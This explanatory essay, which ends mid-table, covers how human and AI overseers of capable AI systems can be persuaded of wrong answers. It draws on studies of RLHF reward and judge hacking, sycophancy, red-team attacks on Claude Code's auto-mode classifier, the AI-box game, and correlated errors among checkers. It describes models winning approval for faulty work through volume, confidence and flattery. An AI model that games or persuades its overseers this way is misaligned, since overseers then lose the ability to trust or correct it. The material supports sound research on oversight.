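# Independent and Simple Overseers for Capable AI Systems, and Their Resistance to Persuasion

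## What is an overseer, and what does it mean to persuade one?

An overseer is a person, program, model or institution that checks an AI system's work or conduct and gives a verdict with consequences. The verdict may change how a model behaves after training, stop a command before it runs, or inform the public about whether a developer's safety claims are justified. A judge is an overseer that reads answers or arguments and decides which are acceptable. The overseen system is the AI system being checked.

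An overseer who knows more than the system can check its work fairly easily. When the system knows more, the overseer has to rely on the system's reports about its own work, and the system may win approval for wrong or harmful work by being convincing. Persuasion here means changing a judge's verdict through communication, whether or not the new verdict is right.

Suppose a shop asks a strong model to rewrite the software that pays its refunds. The model submits a 1,000-line change with a confident explanation claiming that the new code is simpler, covers every case the old code did, and can go live today. But the change has a fault that makes the shop pay twice when two requests for the same refund arrive at the same instant. Before giving a verdict, the overseer may read the explanation, read the code, or run a fixed test, which is a program that feeds the code known inputs and compares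 the results with known answers.

The explanation takes two minutes to read, but it comes entirely from the overseen system. An overseer who reads the code could find the fault, though this may take hours and require knowledge of how simultaneous requests affect a database. A fixed test gives the same result however good the explanation is, but it covers only what its author thought of, which may not include simultaneous requests.

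### Where oversight happens

Oversight begins in training, where a model's answers are scored by a judge whose scores are used to adjust the model. Once people are using the model, oversight applies to individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a second AI model, a classifier, approves or blocks risky actions in the user's place. Since August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

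Oversight can also come from outside the company. An independent auditor examines a developer's models and safety practices and reports its own conclusions. Paid testing is a weaker arrangement. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the auto mode classifier, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% after repairs. Anthropic published those figures itself in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement of the product being tested.

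### Training on approval

Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusted the system to score well with the reward model. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model makes the comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as statistically substituting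 an AI's probability of preferring one answer for a human's. RLAIF costs much less than RLHF but has many of the same problems.

The central problem is that training rewards whatever the judge believes to be good, whether or not it is right. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Training then pushes the system towards high scores while keeping it close to where it started. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Neither formula has a term for whether the answer is right, so correctness affects training only through the judge.

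This problem appeared in the 2017 work. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. Reward hacking means earning a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. The robot hand is a case of judge hacking, in which the score comes from errors in a judge's decisions. The hand needed no plan to deceive anyone, because training produced more of the movements that the evaluators approved.

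Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the same thing happens with language. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and prove that, under light training pressure, it rises when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They then took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on approval can make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the judges reward. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The researchers also instructed a model to write the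 agreeing replies, so the 30–40% figure describes the reward models and is weak evidence of how often a deployed system flatters its users.

An obvious solution is to remove opinion from the score. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses external checks, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker. The fixed test in the refund example is such a reward, and no explanation can change its result. But a system trained on it would still earn full marks for code that pays a refund twice, as long as the test never sends two requests at the same time.

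### False acceptance, false rejection and the capability gap

An overseer makes a false acceptance when it approves something wrong or harmful, and a false rejection when it refuses something correct and harmless. Engineers often call these false negatives and false positives, respectively. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an overseer that approves everything makes no false rejections and one that refuses everything makes no false acceptances.

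Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the false rejection and false acceptance rates for an earlier version of its two-stage classifier. A quick filter, told to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. A slower second stage, which rechecked everything the filter flagged, cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised false acceptances to 17%. Because that 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

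People may do much worse. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which Anthropic had replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, the testers had no code of their own at stake, and the experiment produced no false rejection rate for either the testers or the classifier. The testers' false acceptances involved no persuasion and probably happened because they had stopped reading the prompts.

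The capability gap is the difference in relevant ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In its experiments, language models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's checks, for example by hiding a fault in code. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model gets separate ratings for checking and for evading checks, because the two skills need not grow together. In the party game Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden killer, more capable models improved faster at detection than at deception. In debates over factual questions, more capable models were better judges, but they were roughly no better at winning judges over as debaters. The definition specifies relevant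 ability because a model can be far ahead of its overseer in general ability without being equally far ahead at getting bad work approved.

### Good reasons and bad ones

A judge can change its verdict because of evidence, or because of features that have nothing to do with correctness, such as a confident tone, length, neat formatting or flattery. For the refund code, evidence would be a test in which two requests arrive together, or a pointer to the line that locks the customer's record while a payment goes through.

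Something is evidence that code is correct if it turns up more often with correct code than with faulty code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one code change in ten contains a fault. If the model attaches a confident explanation to 95% of its correct changes and 95% of its faulty ones, the confidence shouldn't alter the judge's estimate that a change has a one in ten chance of being faulty. If 98% of correct changes pass a certain test and only 30% of faulty ones do, a pass should lower that estimate to about one in thirty.

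This also explains why trusting a careful, assured explanation can become a mistake. Among human programmers, such an explanation may well be a sign of careful work. But if judges reward assurance, training will produce it for good and bad code alike, and it will no longer indicate careful work. Amodei and colleagues discuss this general pattern as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

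A judge should be persuaded by good reasons and not by bad ones. A judge that never changed its mind would be safe from bad arguments but useless, because it would reject the corrected refund code along with the faulty version and ignore the report that exposed the fault.

Auto mode tries to keep bad reasons from persuading its classifier by limiting what the classifier receives. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. When Anthropic put the commentary and contents back in, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing, but its test could not separate these two explanations. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest false acceptances, but the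 classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it had lost good reasons for allowing actions along with the bad ones.

The classifier still accepted weak reasons when the agent's commentary was hidden from it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but then treated something vague the user had said, such as a request to "clean up" some work, as permission.

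### Where the worry came from

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who proposed to keep a dangerous AI sealed inside a computer, able only to exchange text with its makers. He replied that the AI would persuade them to release it, because "Humans are not secure." To demonstrate this, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, had sole power to release the AI and could refuse for any reason or none. The gatekeeper would receive $10 for refusing in the first test and $20 in the second, but both gatekeepers let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* recounts three more attempts, of which he won one and lost two, with some people offering thousands of dollars as stakes.

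Three releases in five games is thin evidence, though striking for a player whose only power is words. Both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether good or bad reasons persuaded the gatekeepers, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The game also penalizes gatekeepers only for giving in, not for refusing too much. A gatekeeper can win the money by typing "no" for two hours, but a shop that refuses every code change never gets its refunds working.

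Amodei and colleagues introduced the engineering version of the problem in 2016 as "scalable oversight". They wrote that a designer may be able to tell good work from bad but unable to check it often enough to train a system. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. Asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything would show whether the robot had thrown away something it should have kept, but nobody can ask after every sweep. Training has to rely on signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt, with an occasional careful check.

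Later writers use "scalable oversight" for a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it similarly. In the 2016 sense, the shop's reviewer would find the double payment if given a free afternoon, whereas in the newer sense the reviewer might study the right line for a week without seeing the error.

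Bowman and colleagues tried a design called sandwiching to study the harder problem before AI systems surpass everyone. It uses tasks on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people have to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts, or an answer key, grade the result. People who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial was small, with results from four participants on each task, and the chatbot had no incentive to mislead them. Still, it shows that a weaker overseer can sometimes get better answers by using a system than by working alone.

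### Three proposed properties

One response to the worry is to give the overseer three properties. It should be distinct from the system it checks, so that it does not share that system's blind spots and miss the same mistakes. It should be simple enough for people to inspect, so that they can find its faults before an overseen system does. And it should answer to someone other than the developer under review, so that a company in a hurry cannot suppress an unwelcome verdict.

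Distinctness is a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is by correlated errors, which are mistakes that two overseers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A human and a language model are about as different as two overseers get today, but their errors were still slightly correlated in Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers. The classifier missed the dangerous command in 116 of the 1,053 sessions, and humans caught only 6 of those commands, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The humans and the classifier both missed the command in 110 sessions, where independent errors would have given about 100.

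## How easily are human and AI judges persuaded of wrong answers?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even though nobody was arguing with them. Most of the evidence on how people respond to persuasive AI comes from politics and fundraising, where researchers can recruit thousands of participants and measure how much a conversation sways them.

### Conversations that change people's minds

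Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

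The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though they had good reasons to try hard and some were expert debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
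|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they moved opinions one point more than before, which could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The AI normally sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

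The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders and AI set-ups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

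In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. The fading matters for elections, but it does little to protect an overseer, whose verdict takes effect at once. The faulty refund code goes live on the afternoon the reviewer approves it, even if the reviewer changes their mind months later.

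*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, tested what makes an AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

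The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly by machine, and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

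The study has some evidence that the false claims did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making a large number of claims.

### From opinions to technical work

These results may not show how easily someone checking code would be persuaded of a wrong answer. Political opinions have no agreed correct answer, so *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes measuring persuasion on such questions from the person's initial stance. A participant who moves 12 points towards a policy after hearing accurate facts may have judged well, so the political results don't show how often people accept wrong answers. The donations were real but small, and giving a pound to a children's charity isn't a mistake. Participants also had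 only a chat window and a few minutes, whereas someone reviewing the refund code can run it, ask a colleague, or postpone the decision.

The finding about volume probably transfers better than the effect sizes do. A reviewer with a 1,000-line change and a long explanation has more claims than she can check. People in that position responded to the number of claims and mostly failed to notice which were false.

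*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested people on physics, logic and probability, which are closer to technical work. Expertise did not predict resistance to persuasion in any of the three fields or in all three combined. A liking for effortful thinking did predict it, though modestly. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that scale were about four percentage points less persuadable. In the political experiments of 2026, knowledge made slightly more difference, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Neither result shows how professionals would do in their own field with proper tools and enough time, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

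### How approval selects for persuasion

The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade. A system trained on approval can become more persuasive without being told to, because RLHF favours high-scoring answers, weighting each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a model's wrong answers are plain, and the judge accepts 15% of those. The other 10% are more convincing, with a tidier argument and what looks like better evidence, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Overall, the judge accepts about 20% of wrong answers. Now suppose the convincing style scores high enough that its βr is larger by 2. Convincing answers become e², or about 7.4, times as common relative to plain ones. They now make up 45% of the wrong answers, and the judge accepts about 35% of wrong answers overall. With more training, that figure approaches 60%. This happens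 even though the judge is as careful as before, and the model, like the robot hand, doesn't need to plan it.

The 2025 persuasion study includes a mild version of this with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell because the reward model scored only belief change. In a similar case involving a public model, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

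*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on judges. It used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged work that the models produced before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The programs were judged by students with Python experience, who could write and run their own tests.

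RLHF raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness barely moved. On the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptance rose in all three set-ups:

| Task and training signal | False acceptance before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
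| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the judges made more mistakes on the programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests than before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed score was the cause.

These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, but did not rerun the others. Wen reportedly defends the set-up as realistic, though the source is a reader's comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version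 of the critique.

The table is therefore best read as a historical record, not as a reliable basis for estimating how much ordinary RLHF raises false acceptance. Chandna and colleagues still explicitly accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in practice. But there is no trustworthy measurement of the size of the effect, especially for current models.

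### What persuasion does to an approved answer

A rise in false acceptance matters to anyone who relies on the judge's approval. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Then:

share of accepted answers that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that 70% of answers are correct and that a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 63 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 9% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If persuasion raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 60%, the judge still accepts 63 correct answers but now accepts 18 wrong ones, so about 22% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

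Total approvals rose from 69 to 81. A developer who tracked only approvals would think the model was improving, because persuasion and real improvement both raise that number.

The same formula can be written as odds. Before the verdict, the odds that an answer is correct are p/(1 − p), and the judge's approval multiplies them by a/b. In the example, that multiplier falls from 4.5 to 1.5. If the judge came to accept wrong answers as readily as correct ones, the multiplier would be 1 and approval would provide no information. The probability that an approved answer is correct would then fall from 78% to 70%, the same as before judging. A stricter judge can keep the multiplier up only by reducing b by a larger proportion than a. If a judge halves both, it rejects more than half of the correct answers and its approvals are exactly as unreliable as before.

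### AI judges that hear two sides

AI models now do much of this judging, and they should meet the standard we expect of a court, which must hear both sides before making up its mind but must not favor one side because it hired the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) start from the tension between these two requirements in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, and argue that a decision-maker has to be open to argument without letting the advocates' skill decide the outcome.

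Their experiment used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, using large and small models with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. Each advocate model argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would pick each one about half the time.

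Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that even split. If two advocates meet n times before a judge and win m₁ and m₂ of the cases, the judge's score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. A score of 0 means the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won. Every judge scored above zero. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. The best advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases against the worst.

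That is not necessarily a fault, because in a hard case the better argument may be a good reason to decide one way. Suttle and Lillis found some signs that the substance of the arguments affected the decisions. They gave the arguments from the real case to one copy of an advocate model but not to a second copy. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But when two law graduates compared the same advocates' work, neither ranked GPT-4o last, while the AI judges consistently did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so this is weak evidence that the AI judges were responding to the wrong things. Three of the advocate models also served as judges, and AI judges can favour their own work.

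Changing the order of the arguments is a cleaner test, since order has no bearing on who is right. Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first in the cases that paired their strongest and weakest advocates. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge, and eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position in the order.

Some of those changes are noise, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. A judge that consistent could change its verdict on up to 15% of repeated cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so noise alone could explain the 11% it changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise could explain changes to about 6% of its verdicts. It changed 18%, so order probably did affect its verdicts.

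The 58% belonged to GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model that also had the lowest persuadability score of all 20 judges. That low score seems to reflect an inability to tell the two arguments apart rather than independence. Suttle and Lillis confirmed the suspicion by giving the judges a single argument against the verdict each had reached on its own. GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched 7% to 11% of the time.

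In the one-sided test, how often judges switched also depended on how the argument was presented. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of cases when it read the opposing argument without seeing its earlier verdict, and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to that verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. All four GPT set-ups instead switched less often when they saw their earlier verdict, though GPT-5-nano still switched in more than half of cases. An overseer built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been much safer if it read all the arguments before ruling than if it ruled first and then let the rejected system reply.

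It is uncertain whether more reasoning makes judges harder to persuade. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted persuasion markedly better with reasoning switched on. In the one-sided legal tests, however, the judges with more reasoning were less persuadable in only 19 of 30 comparisons, when chance alone would give about 15. Other researchers have found that wording unrelated to correctness can raise the scores AI judges give to flawed work.

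### Measuring resistance

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog essay, describes an informal experiment in which one AI model defended decisions about purchasing, access to systems and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses, while a second model audited them. In the 150 test cases, the evidence fell just short of what the rules required. In 12% of cases, the auditor began with a correct objection, then approved the decision after a reply that contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence cut this to 4%, but these cases could not show whether the reminder also made the auditor reject decisions it should have approved.

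This is weak evidence even for the claim that the replies caused the false acceptances. The comparison group, in which the audited model couldn't reply, had no false acceptances, but it contained only 25 cases. If the true rate there had been 11%, about what the author found overall without the reminder, 25 cases would still produce no false acceptances roughly one time in twenty. The larger problem is that every case deserved an objection, so the results can't distinguish whether the reminder taught the auditor to weigh evidence or made it refuse everything more often.

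A fair test needs cases where the judge should change its mind as well as cases where it shouldn't. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under misleading arguments and the share of initially wrong answers that become right under good ones. For diagnoses, *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) separately reports how much accuracy a model gains when a clinician who disagrees with it is right and how much it loses when the clinician is wrong.

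The two rates can be combined into one figure for whether a judge should listen at all. Let q be the judge's accuracy before it hears any argument, g the share of its wrong verdicts that good arguments correct, and d the share of its right verdicts that bad arguments overturn. If the overseen system argues for the right answer in a share s of cases, and an argument for the right answer never spoils a verdict that was already right, then:

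accuracy after listening = q + s(1 − q)g − (1 − s)qd

The second term is what the judge gains from good arguments, and the third is what it loses to bad ones. A judge that never changes its mind has g and d both at zero, so its accuracy stays at q. A judge that always gives way has both at one, so its accuracy equals the system's, s. A judge that starts at 80%, accepts 60% of good corrections and gives way to 20% of bad arguments gains from listening only if the system argues for the right answer more than about 57% of the time. This judge's initial verdicts are right four times as often as they are wrong, so bad arguments have many more verdicts to spoil than good ones have to correct. The more accurate a judge already is, the lower d has to be for listening to help.

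The value of s can also change. A system trained against this judge may learn which wrong answers it can defend, so listening to the system's arguments may help the judge now but hurt it after another round of training. That is a reason to measure g and d again whenever the overseen system changes, using arguments from that system.

All of this requires an answer key, which the hardest oversight problems lack. Two checks work without one. Suttle and Lillis reversed the speaking order, since a verdict that depends on who spoke first can't rest on the merits. In the clinical study, the researchers repeated the same objection to a model's diagnosis for ten turns. The objection contains nothing new after the first turn, so a model that gives in on the eighth has changed its answer without learning anything since the first. These checks can expose a bad judge but can't show that a judge is good,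 because one that is always wrong, regardless of speaking order or pressure, passes both.

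## Why should the overseer be distinct from the system it checks?

A second overseer can reveal that a judge is consistently wrong only if the two make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the model that rewrote the refund code overlooked simultaneous requests because its training data contained few examples of that bug. Another copy of the model would probably overlook them too.

The shop could make the review more independent by using a different model, trained by different people on different data, which might notice that nothing locks the customer's record during a payment. It could also give the reviewer different evidence, for example by sending two requests for one refund at the same time and counting the payments. Or it could hide the original model's explanation from the reviewer, including the claim that the new code covers every case the old code did.

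An overseer can be distinct from the system it checks in one way but not in others. A different model may accept the same false claim as the original if it reads the original's explanation. A copy of the original will probably find the fault if it is shown that one refund was paid twice, even though it misses all the same kinds of errors in code.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and a fault goes live only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults go live (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same faults, 10% go live, the same as with one checker.

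The correlation r places a pair of checkers between these extremes. If each misses a share p of faults, independence predicts that both will miss p². The most that both can miss is p, which is p(1 − p) more than that. The correlation is the fraction of this extra amount that actually occurs, so:

share of faults that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4% of faults get past both. The second checker catches 90% of all faults but only 36% of those the first one missed.

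Correlation between two checkers' misses raises their joint failure rate by a larger factor when the checkers are more reliable. If two checkers each miss one fault in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault about once in a million. A correlation of just 0.1 raises that to about one in ten thousand. Joint failures this rare are also very hard to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

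### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would have independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), compared 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

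Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

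The students had made the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, several programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared faults. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also warned that they had tested versions of only one small program, and that N-version programming could still be useful even though it was less reliable than predicted.

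Some advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got a similar result, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed all 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

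Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting therefore removed the faults found in only one program but had almost no effect on the fault that many programs shared.

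### How alike are AI models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

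This measure differs from r, which concerns whether two checkers are wrong on the same cases, even if their wrong answers differ. Sharing a wrong answer with the system it checks matters a great deal for a judge that grades from its own knowledge, because the judge will mark that answer as correct.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In the set of 71, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points more often if they came from the same company. In the larger set, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared basic design added 7.6.

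Kim and colleagues also used individual models' answers to grade the other models. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that grades against its own answers rejects the correct answer to any question it got wrong, so a capability gap produces false rejections as well as false acceptances.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they think alike. Their measure, CAPA, is:

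(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

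Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation across existing models, all tested on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show that making a model more capable makes its mistakes more like those of other models.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. They converted each panel's average correlation, r, into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the size of the panel. This number describes how much the average vote would vary by chance, and it cannot exceed 1/r, however large the panel is.

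| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
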